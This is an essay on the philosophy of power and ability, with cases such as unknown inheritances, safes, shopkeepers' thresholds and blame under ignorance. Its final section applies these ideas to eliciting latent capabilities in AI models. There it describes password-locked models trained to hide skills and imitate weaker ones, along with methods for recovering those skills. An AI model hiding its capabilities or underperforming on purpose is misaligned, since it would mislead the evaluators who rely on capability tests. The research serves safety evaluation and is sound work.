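In *Introducing Powerblindness*, Kurzman describes his family's housekeeper, whom he thought of as a friend. She came to their parties as a guest, shared gossip, and visited them in the hospital. One day, while she was carrying her vacuum cleaner from her car, her phone accidentally called theirs, and the call was recorded. She was ill, and she had to park farther away than usual because Kurzman had forgotten to move his car. She called the family filthy, lazy pigs who took advantage of a poor, sick woman, and said she cleaned up after them only because she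 needed the money.

Kurzman had always known that he paid the woman who cleaned his house. He passes all three of Abizadeh's tests for the power to get his house cleaned, because he wanted it clean, hired her, and hired her for that reason. He overlooked how unequal the relationship was, and perhaps that some of her friendliness came from needing the job. If she was friendly because she thought he wanted it, he also had an elicitory power that he mistook for friendship.

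Abizadeh describes a similar case in which a society is very attentive to how light-skinned people wish to be treated. Somebody with darker skin might buy skin-lightening cream to get this treatment, knowing exactly what the cream was for, while somebody with light skin gets it without doing anything and could easily suppose that people are just polite.

The powerblindness paper identifies five forms of powerblindness. Some people don't notice that they belong to a privileged group. Others believe that all groups have equal power, or think only about the ways they are subordinate. Some admit that their group is privileged but claim to be an exception. Others believe that the present hierarchy is deserved or inevitable. This last belief isn't really ignorance of power, because an aristocrat may know exactly how much power he has and think he deserves it.

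None of these mistakes prevents people from getting what they want. Nora's ignorance is a problem because she has to act before her shares are any use to her, and nobody has told her to. By contrast, a powerblind person has already hired the housekeeper, or is surrounded by people who defer to him without being asked. According to Kurzman, the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins has argued that the people with less power in such relationships often understand them better. Domestic workers may know a great deal about their employers, who know little about them. So a person's sincere denial that she has power is weak evidence that she has none, and the people who work for her may be better judges of whether she does.

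### Sixty cousins

Suppose Nora's great-uncle had instead divided his shares among sixty cousins, giving each 1 percent of the company. Each cousin knows about her own share and would like the ferries to use cleaner fuel. But none knows how the others feel, and each assumes that hardly anybody agrees with her. The chairman and the small investors will cast their 40 percent against the change, so it will take 41 cousins to win. Do the cousins have power over the company?

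A remark David Hume made in 1741 raises the same question about whole countries. He found it surprising that a few people can so easily govern the many, since force is always on the side of the governed. He concluded that rulers have only opinion to support them. If soldiers and citizens all stopped obeying at once, no government could make them start again.

Some of that opinion is about what other people think. Lukes and Haglund discuss a greengrocer in an essay by the Czech dissident Václav Havel. The greengrocer has a sign in his window that says "Workers of the World, Unite!" Nobody reads it, and he doesn't expect to persuade anybody. But together with thousands of others, the sign reminds people what everyone else is doing and what will happen to them if they don't do the same. Each shopkeeper complies partly because the others do, and by complying adds to the pressure on them.

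### Who goes first

The sociologist Mark Granovetter described in 1978 how much can depend on people's expectations of one another. Give each person a *threshold*, which is the number of others who must already be taking part before she will join in. Consider ten shopkeepers who all want to take down their signs, and who have the thresholds

0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9.

The shopkeeper with a threshold of 0 takes her sign down whatever the others do. The next one needs one person to act first, so she follows. Two signs are now down, which is enough for the third shopkeeper, and so on until all ten are gone.

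Now change a single number, so that the second shopkeeper needs to see two others act instead of one:

0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9.

The first shopkeeper takes down her sign, but none of the others follow. An observer would see nine loyal shopkeepers and one troublemaker, although the two streets are almost identical and everybody in both wants the same thing.

The economist Timur Kuran applied this idea to revolutions. People who live under a repressive government often pretend to support it, which Kuran calls "preference falsification". Because people can see the signs in other people's windows but not their thresholds, they underestimate how many others would like to take their signs down. A small event can then set off a change that surprises everyone, including those who bring it about. Kuran used this to explain why hardly anyone foresaw the Eastern European revolutions of 1989.

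On the second street, the two shopkeepers with thresholds of 2 could change the outcome with a phone call. If they agreed to take down their signs together, each would count the other as well as the first shopkeeper. Three signs would then be down, the shopkeeper with a threshold of 3 would join, and the rest would follow. But learning that everybody on the street privately agrees with them wouldn't necessarily help, because they are waiting for people to act, and somebody who agrees may still leave her sign in the window.

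### When good news keeps people at home

*Protests as Strategic Games*, a 2019 paper by Davide Cantoni, David Yang, Noam Yuchtman and Jane Zhang, describes an experiment in Hong Kong which found that people were less willing to join a protest if they expected others to join. Threshold models assume the opposite. The researchers surveyed more than a thousand university students before an antigovernment march on July 1, 2016, asking whether they planned to go and how many others they expected to go. The students earned money for accurate guesses. The day before the march, the researchers told a randomly chosen group of them how many fellow students planned to take part, and asked for new estimates. After the march, they asked who had gone.

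Because the researchers randomly chose which students got the information, they could separate the effect of students' beliefs from everything else that makes people protest. Students became less likely to go if they learned that turnout would be higher than they had thought, and more likely to go if they learned that it would be lower.

This could happen with the sixty cousins. Suppose voting means spending a whole day at the company's annual meeting. A cousin who hears that 55 of the others are going may decide to stay home, since 41 votes are enough. If every cousin hears this and reasons the same way, nobody will go and the chairman will win.

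Thresholds can still matter. The march in Hong Kong was an annual event that the police had allowed, and one more marcher made little difference to how dangerous it was. A shopkeeper who takes down her sign alone might lose her shop, so she has a much stronger reason to wait for others. But the experiment does show that telling people how much support they have can make them less likely to act.

### Does a majority already have power?

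One reason to say that each member of a group has some power is that the group can win even if no member is decisive. Abizadeh imagines three assassins who want to push a car over a cliff with their victim in the trunk. Any two of them could do it, and all three push. No one assassin is needed or could do it alone, but each exercises some power together with the others. Similarly, each of the sixty cousins has some power over the ferry company if at least 41 of them would vote together, even though her own 1 percent won't decide anything.

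It would also be odd if dividing Nora's shares made the power disappear. Her votes would win if she cast them, and so would the cousins' votes if they cast theirs. If Nora has power because one form would be enough, the cousins arguably have it because 41 forms would be.

The opposing argument is that the cousins, unlike Nora, have no single mind that can decide to act. Gilabert's definition applies to individuals, individuals who act in concert, and collective agents such as unions, parties and states. Sixty people who have never spoken to each other are neither acting in concert nor a collective agent. A worker may be very weak when bargaining alone but much stronger in a union. It seems more natural to say that the workers gained power by forming the union than that they discovered a power they already had.

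Telling people what they can do also has a less predictable effect on a group than on one person. One letter would be enough to put Nora in charge of the company. If a lawyer wrote to all sixty cousins and said that together they could replace the board, each would still have to guess what the others would do. Some might stay at home because they expected too few people to come, and others because they expected enough to come without them. Even when everyone in a group knows a plan would work, they may not be able to rely on each other to follow it, as Ana and Ben found when they tried to meet.

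So whether a majority would gain power by learning of its support depends on what was holding it back. If people stayed quiet only because they thought they were alone, the news might be all they need, and their position is then close to Nora's. If each is waiting for somebody else to go first, they still need a way to act together. If they are relying on others to do the work, the news may make things worse.

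Sometimes another person's power holds people back. Dowding warns against assuming that someone must be stopping every powerless group, since people can fail to organize without any opponent. Lukes and Haglund accept this but think he stops looking for an opponent too early. They point out that employers in the United States who break the law to keep unions out face only mild penalties, which makes it harder for workers to organize. If the ferry chairman refused to give the cousins a list of shareholders, their failure to find each other would be partly his doing.

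Finally, a majority may get its way before its members know they are a majority. Imagine a government that accepts Hume's point that force is on the side of the governed. It takes secret polls and cuts the price of bread because it fears what people will do when they realize how many of them are angry. If it would have lowered rents had people been angry about rents, then by Abizadeh's test the people have elicitory power over it, even though each of them believes she is the only one complaining.

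## Does the answer depend on whether we want to advise, blame or guard against someone?

A government that takes secret polls wants to know what its people would do if they learned how many of them were angry. An activist deciding whether to call a strike next week wants to know how many workers will turn up, given what they believe now. Both might ask how much power the people have, and they may well need different answers.

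Steven Lukes (2005), in *Power: A Radical View*, builds on Morriss's three answers to the question of why we need a concept of power. The first purpose is practical, because we want to know what we can do ourselves, who could help us, and who could harm us. The second is moral, because people can escape blame by showing that they lacked the power to do something, as a suspect does with an alibi. The third is evaluative, because we judge a society partly by whether its members can meet their own needs and partly by whether they are free from the power of others.

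Brian Barry remarked that the powerful people in any society must include those the CIA would want to bribe. By that test Nora is powerful, although she doesn't know that she owns most of the ferry company, because the CIA could tell her about her shares before offering her money. But it would have no reason to bribe Maisy to open the safe. She doesn't know the combination, so the CIA would have to give it to her, and if it could do that, it could have anyone else open the safe instead.

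### What should the ignorant person do?

Many philosophers hold that "ought" implies "can", meaning that you ought to do something only if you are able to do it. Schwarz gives the example of Jones, who is lost in the woods. You might say that he ought to use the map on his phone, but you would take it back if you learned that the battery was dead.

*Objective consequentialism* is the view that you ought to do whatever would in fact have the best consequences, out of everything you could do. Howard-Snyder (1997), in *The Rejection of Objective Consequentialism*, argues that this view conflicts with the principle that "ought" implies "can". A chess novice can make any of many series of moves, at least one of which would beat the former world champion Anatoly Karpov, yet the novice can't beat Karpov. Finding the action with the best consequences is usually at least as hard as finding those moves,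 so we usually can't produce the best consequences either. If "ought" implies "can", it is then false that we ought to produce them.

Howard-Snyder doesn't think ability requires certain success. Pete Sampras could ace most tennis players even though he sometimes failed, so perhaps someone is able to do something if choosing to do it makes success very likely. Someone might object that a novice who beat Karpov by a fluke would have been able to beat him on that occasion. Howard-Snyder answers that guessing right about consequences over the long run is about as unlikely as such a fluke. So if we accept the objection, objective consequentialism would have about a one in a billion chance of being true.

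The example of Maisy's safe comes from Carlson's (1999) reply in *The Oughts and Cans of Objective Consequentialism*. Carlson doubts that you are unable to produce the best consequences, since you can dial the right number, and dialing it opens the safe. Even if there is a sense in which you can't open the safe, objective consequentialism doesn't require you to open it in that sense. It requires you to dial 448-961-5237, which you can do.

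This may give a moral theory an endless list of duties, such as dialing a certain number or moving a certain pawn, but each action is required for the same reason, which is that nothing else would turn out better. *The Rejection of Objective Consequentialism: A Comment* also argues that Howard-Snyder doesn't take seriously enough the option of restricting the theory to actions we can perform, though it finds other problems with the restricted theory.

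Vuko Andrić argues that the considerations behind "ought implies can" count against objective consequentialism, even if the principle itself doesn't. This seems plausible in Maisy's case. If it would be unreasonable to demand that she open the safe, it isn't much more reasonable to demand that she dial ten particular digits when she has no way of knowing which ones.

Carlson seems right that there is no contradiction, but his reply works better for an adviser who knows the combination than for Maisy. "You can open it, just dial 448-961-5237" is good advice, and once she hears it, she knows the combination too. If nobody tells her, she can't act on the fact that she ought to dial that number.

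Schwarz then supposes that Maisy could prevent a tragedy by opening the safe. She knows that one of the numbers she could dial would open it. It still seems wrong to say that she is obliged to open the safe, and nobody would blame her for leaving it shut. Schwarz thinks that calling her obliged but blameless ignores the role of "ought" in guiding people's choices, so he takes the "can" that "ought" implies to be the transparent one.

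### Why curing the patient is not an option

Frank Jackson's example of the three drugs shows what goes wrong if we use the effective sense when deciding what to do. Jill, the physician, knows that drug A would bring relief, and that one of drugs B and C is a cure and the other a poison. Suppose that a cure is worth 10, relief is worth 8, and death is worth −1,000. Drug A has a value of 8. Drugs B and C each have an expected value of

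½ × 10 + ½ × (−1,000) = −495.

So Jill ought to give drug A, even though she knows for certain that one of the other drugs would be better.

But suppose we add "cure the patient" to her list of options. It has a value of 10, which is higher than drug A's, and she can do it in the effective sense. She even knows that she can. If it belongs on the list, she ought to cure the patient, and we are again recommending something she doesn't know how to do.

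Schwarz concludes that we have to describe an agent's options in a way that is transparent to her. She must have no reasonable doubt about which choice would amount to doing the thing described, so knowing that she can do it isn't enough. "Give drug B" meets this requirement, at least if we trust the labels, but "cure the patient" doesn't.

Schwarz reaches a similar conclusion from a puzzle about "ought" and "can". The puzzle concerns what someone ought to do given her own limited information, as when we say that a physician ought to examine a patient before treating him. It goes as follows:

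1. What an agent ought to do, in this sense, depends only on her perspective. Two people with the same perspective ought to do the same thing.
2. If she ought to do something, she can do it.
3. So her perspective must settle that she can do it.
4. Her perspective settles this only if her evidence guarantees it.
5. So her evidence must guarantee that she can do whatever she ought to do.

This is surprising, because people are often unsure what they can do. The puzzle gets worse if "ought" also implies "can't do better". A chess player who could make a better move with her rook isn't required to move her bishop. So it seems her evidence must also establish that she has no better option than the one she ought to take.

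Now suppose somebody has secretly thrown away drug A and put the poison in its packet. Jill's perspective is the same as before, but she can no longer give drug A. Schwarz would say she ought to give the drug in the packet labeled A. She can do this, and it would have been a good description of her option even if nobody had touched the packet, since she could never completely rule out a mix-up.

But she can't completely rule out other problems either. The packet might be empty, or she might have undiagnosed epilepsy and be about to have a seizure. Perhaps she ought only to *try* to open the packet. If we keep reasoning this way, her real options are special acts of trying or deciding, which Schwarz calls "willings" and which are supposed to be available to her beyond doubt.

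Schwarz admits that this looks crazy. Someone with a severe fear of spiders may not know whether she could even bring herself to try to touch one. But he suggests that the idea is nearly right as an account of how we represent our own choices. His imagined robot, which learns by trial and error what its motors do, would often be unsure whether a command would raise its arm, but it would gain little from doubting whether it could choose the command.

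In ordinary conversation, though, we ignore remote possibilities such as seizures. "Jill ought to give drug A" is fine until somebody mentions a possible mix-up.

These options are narrower than the transparent abilities Schwarz defined in *Ability and possibility*. Dotty, who wrongly believes her door is locked, has the transparent ability to leave the room. But she can't take that option for granted when she decides what to do. From her perspective, the option is to try the handle, and whether she ought to do so depends on how sure she is that the door is locked and what she would lose by trying. A friend who knows the door is unlocked can tell her that she can leave. So even for advice, it matters whether we are asking what Dotty should do on her own or what we should tell her.

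### When is ignorance an excuse?

Simon checks into a hotel, flips what looks like an ordinary light switch, and sets off the fire alarm. Nobody would blame him, because he didn't know it would do that and had no reason to suspect it. Kittle (2015) uses this example, which comes from Carl Ginet, in *Free will and the ability to do otherwise* to ask why Simon has an excuse.

Ignorance doesn't always excuse people. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* describes a pilot who begins to take off without disengaging the gust lock, a device that holds a parked plane's control surfaces still. She doesn't know the lock is on. But if she is to blame for not knowing, perhaps because she skipped a check, she is also to blame for the takeoff. Philosophers call an act that leaves someone culpably ignorant a "benighting act".

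Some philosophers think this reasoning implies that blame must always trace back to something a person did while consciously believing it was wrong. We can't directly choose what to believe, so we can be to blame for ignorance only because of something we did earlier. If the pilot skipped the check while thinking it was wrong to skip it, she is to blame. If she didn't realize it was wrong, we have to ask whether she was to blame for *that* ignorance, and look further back for an act she did believe was wrong. Michael Zimmerman and Neil Levy think such acts are rare, which would mean that we blame people far too often. Gideon Rosen thinks we can hardly ever be confident of having found one.

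Other philosophers set a lower standard. In Ishtiyaque Haji's example, Tara is drinking her third gin and tonic. She believes getting drunk is wrong but isn't thinking about it at the moment, and Haji holds that she may still be to blame. Others require only that a person was capable of realizing she was doing something wrong. A lower standard seems better for the pilot. Someone who runs through her checks carelessly may never consciously decide to do anything wrong, and it is hard to believe this clears her of blame for a crash.

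Simon's case also raises the question of whether he lacked knowledge or control. Most philosophers treat knowledge and control as separate conditions on blame. Ginet, for example, says that Simon had control over the alarm, since he could have left the switch alone, but that his ignorance excuses him. Kittle objects that Simon also warmed the switch by a twentieth of a degree and sent a spider scurrying behind a cupboard. On Ginet's account, he controlled these events as much as he controlled the switch, which is hard to believe.

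Kittle proposes that some of the knowledge we require for blame is part of being able to do otherwise. He describes two men in a burning building, each behind a door with a keypad. Tim knows the code for his door, but Tom doesn't know his. Tom has what Kittle calls the *non-intentional* ability to escape, because he can deliberately enter digits that would open the door. Tim also has the *epistemic* ability, because he knows which digits would open his. If control and knowledge were entirely separate, the two men would have equal control over whether they escaped, and Tom would merely have a better excuse for staying. Kittle finds it much more plausible that Tim controls whether he escapes and Tom doesn't.

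He adds that philosophers who separate the two conditions still make control depend partly on knowledge. They usually say that a person has control only if she is acting intentionally, and no one can act intentionally without some idea of what they are doing. Kittle also doubts that full knowledge is necessary. A true belief based on good evidence would probably give Tim enough control.

In another version, Tim doesn't know the code, but he knows that a book a minute's walk away lists the code for every door. He is absorbed in his reading and doesn't bother to fetch the book until the fire has blocked the way and he can't get out. He is still partly responsible, because he had a way to escape earlier and knew about it. Howard-Snyder similarly says that ignorance, when it results from our own failings, excuses us no more than any other inability does.

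Kittle's proposal seems right about Tom, whose problem is that he can't get out. It fits Simon less well, because he could easily have left the switch alone. "I couldn't help it" would be a strange excuse when he could say "I didn't know". If ignorance can excuse people either by taking away their power or without doing so, we can't infer that someone lacked power just because she isn't to blame.

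Responsibility also involves more than blame. In Hayward and Lukes (2012), *Nobody to Shoot?*, a dialogue about power and social structure, Lukes considers city officials whose routine decisions leave poor people without decent housing. The officials may not see this as a problem. Lukes still counts them as powerful if they could make a difference, partly because political responsibility concerns what people should do next as well as what they have already done. Similarly, it would be unfair to blame Nora for the smoke the ferries produced last month, but once somebody tells her about her shares, it is fair to ask what she will do about the smoke.

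### A child with a loaded gun

A four-year-old finds a loaded gun and thinks it is a toy. Everybody in the room is in danger. Her ignorance does not reduce the danger and may well increase it, since a child who knew the gun was real might put it down.

Morriss's practical purpose seems to cover the child's case. Lukes says we need to know, among other things, what people might do to us in unexpected circumstances or when they are behaving irrationally. But a loose roof tile can also kill people, and we don't call it powerful, so perhaps the child has only the capacity to cause harm, not power.

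Abizadeh draws a distinction of this kind between causal powers, which any object can have, and the power of an agent, which is at heart the capacity to get what she might want. He describes a predatory movie mogul whose crimes eventually put him in prison. The mogul caused his own imprisonment, but he didn't exercise power in doing so, because he neither intended nor favored it. The same is true of the child if she shoots her brother by accident.

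It doesn't follow that she had no power before the gun went off. Abizadeh says that the man who is robbed after taking out his wallet had the power to get himself robbed, which an undercover police officer might use to catch a thief. Similarly, one could say that the child has the power to shoot her brother but has not exercised it on purpose. But the officer knows about the thieves, whereas the child, if she wanted to hurt her brother, would be more likely to bite him than to shoot him.

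Lukes, following Anthony Kenny, distinguishes the powers of things like fire, which burns dry wood whenever the two meet, from those of rational agents, who can usually choose whether to exercise them. The child can choose whether to pull the trigger, but not whether to shoot someone, because she doesn't know that pulling the trigger would do that. So she has power over the trigger, but it seems wrong to say that she has power over whether her brother lives.

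Whether someone recognizes what they can do affects which precautions make sense. An armed robber might put down his gun if you threatened him with prison or offered him money. Threatening the child with punishment for shooting people would be useless, since she doesn't think she would be shooting anybody. It would be better to distract her and take the gun away.

Suppose, though, that the adults are afraid to take the gun and try to keep her happy instead. They know she loves ice cream, so they bring her some before she asks. If she preferred cake, they would bring her cake. She has no idea why they are being so nice, but by Abizadeh's test she has elicitory power over them, because what they do varies with what she wants, even though she isn't doing anything to get it.

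When we are guarding against someone, we need to know how likely she is to cause the harm in any way, including by accident. We don't need to worry about everything that people are effectively able to do. If a thousand bank customers each tried one random ten-digit combination, the chance that any of them would open the vault would be about one in ten million, which the bank can reasonably ignore. The risk is much higher when a child finds a gun, because it has only one trigger and a child may well pull it for fun.

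To guard against someone, we also need to know how easily her abilities could change. If a scrap of paper with the vault's combination on it goes missing, any customer who finds it could open the vault. So what a person could do after learning a single fact can matter more than what she can do now.

### Powers that a society gives people

Suppose a government promises to pay the heating bills of anyone who fills in a certain form, but hardly anyone has heard of the form. In the effective sense, every citizen can have a warm house, yet people are still cold. If we are asking whether people can meet their own needs, we should care whether they know how, or could easily find out.

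The answer is different when we are asking whether people are free from the power of others. Suppose a country has laws like those of Victorian England, where a husband can take his wife's earnings, and one husband has never heard of this law. His wife keeps her money, but only until somebody explains the law to him. She is much less secure than she would be if he had no such right, and their society deserves no credit for his ignorance.

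Ignorance therefore matters differently for the two halves of Morriss's evaluative purpose, because a right may do little for a holder who doesn't know about it while still threatening someone else.

### Isn't power just a fact about a person?

One objection is that if power is a disposition like fragility, it should be a fact about the person who has it and shouldn't depend on whether we want to advise her, blame her, or keep her away from the safe. A glass, for example, is equally fragile whether someone wants to pack it or smash it.

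But several facts can be true of a person, and our purposes can determine which of them we are asking about. Two towns may be ten miles apart for a pilot and thirty for a driver who has to go around a mountain, and both distances are correct. Similarly, one of the numbers Maisy could dial would open the safe, but she doesn't know which one, and trying them all would take her centuries. These facts are the same whether a security guard or a friend is asking about her.

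Morriss says that someone who celebrates people's power to satisfy their wants isn't disagreeing with someone who laments their lack of power to develop themselves. Haugaard (2010), in *Power: a 'family resemblance' concept*, goes further and treats "power" as a family of related concepts, but denies that this leads to relativism. Lukes prefers a single general concept. He extends a definition by John Locke and says that to have power is to be able to make or receive any change, or to resist it. This would let the objector say that power is one thing, but it is too general to help with Maisy or the child, because it leaves open what "able" means.

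The objection is stronger when people seem to really disagree. Lukes thinks that reasonable people can agree on all the facts and still disagree about where power lies, because their moral and political views differ. Two of Nora's neighbors might know everything about her inheritance and still argue over whether she has had power since her great-uncle died. If one means that she could have replaced the board and the other means that she had no way of knowing that she could, they can stop arguing. If they continue, they are probably arguing about something else, such as whether Nora deserves any criticism.

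Tying power to responsibility also risks circularity. Lukes says that the powerful are those whom we judge or can hold responsible for important outcomes. But we often hold people responsible because they had the power to do something. If we called someone powerful only because we wanted to blame her, her power couldn't justify the blame. To avoid this, our purpose should determine only what kind of ability we are looking for. Whether Tim could have reached the book before the fire did is a fact about him and the building, even if we ask because we want to know whether he is to blame. It is a further, moral question whether he should have fetched it.

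People also cannot choose whichever sense of "power" suits them. Suppose the ferry chairman assures investors that he can cut the fleet's smoke whenever he likes, and later tells a judge that he was powerless to cut it. He could not defend himself by saying that investors and judges have different purposes. He would have to say which ability he lacked, perhaps by claiming that nobody had told him which ships had broken filters. The judge could then check whether that was true and whether the chairman had ever asked.

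## Does a trained AI model have a capability that nobody has drawn out of it?

A company about to release an AI model may want to know whether the model could help someone break into a bank's computers. The company can ask the model to try. If the model fails, it may lack the skill, or the company may have asked in the wrong way. Like Maisy with the safe, the testers don't know which input would work, if any would. Here the ignorance is the testers', whatever the model may know about its own abilities.

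Most research on this concerns large language models, which work with *tokens* (words or parts of words). Given some text, the model assigns a probability to each token that might come next. A separate program picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Developers first train the model to predict a huge amount of text, which produces a *base model*. They then train it further, often with *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts tasks and successful attempts are made more likely. *Elicitation* means using prompts, sampling, tools or further training to bring out what a model can do. A *latent capability* is something the model could do under suitable elicitation but that nobody has yet seen it do.

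### What is it for a model to be able to do something?

Testers usually give a model many questions and count the right answers, but the score depends on how they ask. Models often solve more math problems if the prompt tells them to reason step by step, and it would be odd to say that this instruction taught them mathematics. One could therefore say that a model can do a task if it reliably succeeds under *some* conditions, including some choice of prompt.

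This is close to the possibility analysis of "can", and it similarly attributes abilities that aren't there. Suppose a prompt tells the model to answer "57" to everything and then asks for 23 + 34. The model gives the right answer without adding.

Philosophers have tried to fix this by borrowing the idea behind G. E. Moore's "if she tried". On their conditional analysis, a model can do *A* if and only if there are some background conditions in which the following reliably holds:

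If the model's output is best explained by its being directed at doing *A*, then the model succeeds in doing *A*.

Being "directed at" something plays the role of trying, but doesn't require intentions. We can often test for it by changing the prompt. If a model is adding, its answer should change when we replace 23 with 24, and should stay the same when we replace "23 + 34" with "the sum of 23 and 34". The model that answers "57" to everything fails the first half of this test, as does a model that has memorized an exam's answers, once we give it new questions.

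If a model shows a skill only when given an unusual prompt, it had the skill before anybody found the prompt, because the analysis requires only that suitable conditions exist. In Schwarz's terms, the skill is an effective ability.

The analysis also explains the effect of a filter that blocks every harmful answer before it reaches users. The model keeps its general ability to give such answers, but nobody can get one through the filter. Training a model to refuse harmful requests is a harder case. Usually the model tries less often but still succeeds when it tries. But suppose the training worked so well that no prompt could make it try. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, just as Lehrer's man with the aversion to red candy would take a piece if he chose to. Yet most people would say that the man can't take the candy and the model can't give a harmful answer.

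### Prompts that supply the skill

We also need to say which conditions count. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of translating single words from French. If a model does better when the prompt asks it to imitate a professional translator, it presumably knew the words already. Including a French–English dictionary in the prompt would also help, but then the prompt would be supplying the knowledge.

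Greenblatt and colleagues say a model *possesses* a capability if it performs well with some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that doesn't effectively provide the capability. The capability is *hidden* from anyone who doesn't know such a prompt. A skill can therefore be hidden from the company that built the model but known to a user who has found one.

A model that looks words up in a dictionary can pass tests of whether it is directed at translating. It gives a different answer when we ask for a different word, and the same answer when we rephrase the question. To detect the lookup, we would have to change a dictionary entry. If the model then translates *chat* as "dog", it was looking words up. That is a skill too, but it doesn't require already knowing the translations, just as someone can open a safe without having learned the combination if it is in front of her.

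Prompts are only one way to get more out of a model. This table orders some common methods roughly from the lightest to the heaviest:

| What people do | What they add |
|---|---|
| Reword the prompt, or ask for step-by-step reasoning | Almost nothing about the task |
| Put a few solved examples in the prompt | The format, and hints about the method |
| Draw many answers and keep the best | A way to tell good answers from bad ones |
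| Connect the model to tools, such as a search engine | Outside information and abilities |
| Fine-tune the model, meaning train it a little more, on a few demonstrations | A small change to the model itself |
| Run reinforcement learning on many tasks | A lot of practice with feedback |
| Train the model on many answers from a stronger one, which is called *distillation* | Methods that the model may never have used |

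Near the bottom of the table, it becomes doubtful that the model already had the skill. A model that needs lengthy distillation before it can do something is like the adult who has not yet studied Finnish.

There is no obvious point at which eliciting a skill turns into teaching it. It is better to ask how much of the skill the training could have contained than whether the training changed the model. Even a little fine-tuning changes the numbers that define a model and so strictly produces a new one, but calling all training teaching for that reason seems too strict if a tiny amount of training produces a large skill.

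### Locking a skill on purpose

Hidden capabilities are hard to study with natural examples, because when a model starts to do something after fine-tuning, researchers often can't tell whether it already had the skill. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by hiding skills deliberately. They trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate the poor answers of a much weaker model. Then they tried to recover the good answers without using the password.

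In the programming task, for example, the locked model had 7 billion *parameters*, the numbers that training adjusts. Without the password, it wrote code about as badly as a model with 1 billion. The other main tasks were mathematics problems, multiple-choice questions, and explaining what was wrong with a piece of code.

For tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. The multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because each answer contains so little information. One solved problem can't contain the whole skill of programming, so the training must have brought out something the model already had.

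The researchers found other evidence for this when they locked a model on both programming and mathematics. Demonstrations in one subject helped unlock the other, even if the two had different passwords. They also trained locked models on answers from a mediocre model, Llama 7B. The locked models outperformed Llama, so they can't have learned everything from it. But they often performed well below their level with the password, which suggests that poor demonstrations bring out only part of a skill.

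Sometimes nobody can demonstrate a skill, but people can recognize success. Greenblatt and colleagues tried several kinds of training for this situation. In one, the locked model attempted 640 problems in each of 50 rounds, and the researchers trained it on 64 of its best attempts from each round. This recovered most of the programming skill, but it worked much less well for mathematics when the locked model was imitating a very weak one, because the locked model rarely produced a good solution. A model locked into producing random tokens didn't improve at all, because it had no successes to learn from.

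These experiments may make hidden skills look easier to recover than they usually are, because the researchers had trained their models specifically on the skills they then hid. In a toy version, models that had the lock from the start of training took two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock as models that learned the skill before it was locked, though the number was still small.

### Skills that appear before the prompt works

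A model's skills can also be hidden unintentionally. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, trained small image generators on pictures of large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles. They then asked for small blue circles, which were not in the training data. In some training runs, the models drew them almost perfectly after about 8,000 steps, but in others they never learned to do it on request.

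But the researchers could get small blue circles from all the models after about 6,000 steps. One method was to ask for a stronger blue than they wanted. Another was to add the part that stood for "blue" to the numbers inside the model that represented the request. So for about 2,000 steps, and in some runs indefinitely, the models could draw small blue circles but didn't when asked normally.

Unlike the dictionary, these interventions do not seem to have supplied the skill themselves. A dictionary would have helped from the beginning, but neither intervention succeeded much before 6,000 steps, and both started to succeed at about the same point. This suggests that we can generally tell eliciting from teaching by applying the same treatment to a model that lacks the skill. If it works there too, the treatment is supplying the skill.

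Park and colleagues found something similar with photographs of celebrities. After 2 million training steps, a model still didn't produce women wearing hats when prompted to, but they could make it do so by intervening on its internal representations. This shows that a capability can remain out of reach of ordinary prompts even after long training. These were small models doing simple tasks, so it's uncertain how often the same thing happens in large ones.

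### One right answer in a hundred

A model usually gives a different answer each time someone asks it the same question, because the program that picks tokens does so partly at random. So a model may get a problem right only occasionally. Researchers measure this with *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of *k* answers is right. If each answer has probability *p* of being right, independently of the others, then

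pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If the model is right 1 percent of the time, pass@1 is 1 percent and pass@100 is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent. The model would have to give 69 answers to have a better than even chance of getting at least one right, and 459 to have a 99 percent chance.

Sampling a model repeatedly is much like dialing a safe at random. It's slightly worse, since Maisy can avoid repeating a number, but a model may give the same wrong answer many times. A high pass@k might therefore show only that the model was given many tries.

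An extreme case is a program that picks every token at random from a vocabulary of 100,000. Its chance of writing a particular 100-token answer is 1 in 10^500. With unlimited attempts, it would eventually write a correct proof of any theorem whose proof fits in the space allowed. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines a model's "capability boundary" as the set of problems it would solve at least once given unlimited attempts. Taken literally, this definition puts nearly every problem within the random program's boundary. This is the effective reading of "can" again, and we learn as little from it about the program as we did about Maisy.

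A model that gets a page of algebra right 1 percent of the time must have learned something relevant, because that rate is vastly better than chance. Getting a correct answer from it is also practical, since it takes about a hundred attempts on average, while random guessing might take 10^500.

But someone still has to find the one right answer among the hundred. If the task is to write a program that passes certain tests, a computer can run all hundred programs and keep one that passes. A person with the model and the tests will then end up with a working program 63 percent of the time. A safe also provides a perfect test, because the door opens when the combination is right.

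If there is no test and the person picks an answer at random, the chance of success falls back to 1 percent. Picking the most common answer may not help either. If the right answer comes up 10 percent of the time and a particular wrong answer comes up 30 percent of the time, the most common answer will usually be wrong. So even when a model and a checker together can solve a problem, it can be misleading to say that the model alone can.

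Even a perfect checker won't help if wrong answers are dangerous. If a model controls a drug pump and is right once in a hundred times, its pass@100 doesn't matter much, because the first mistake may kill the patient.

### Does reinforcement learning teach models anything?

Since 2024, AI companies have greatly improved their models' mathematics and programming through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. One explanation is that the models learn new ways of reasoning. Another is that they already produced the right answers occasionally, and the training only makes those answers more common. If the second explanation is right, base models had a great deal of capability that nobody had drawn out.

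In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this with pass@k. They gave the same problems to base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and to versions of those models trained with reinforcement learning. If the training had taught the models to solve new problems, the trained versions should have stayed ahead however many attempts each model got.

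The trained models solved more problems when they got one attempt at each, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them on every mathematics benchmark. On a set of problems called Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percent more of the problems than its trained version when each got 128 attempts. Results were similar for programming and for problems with pictures.

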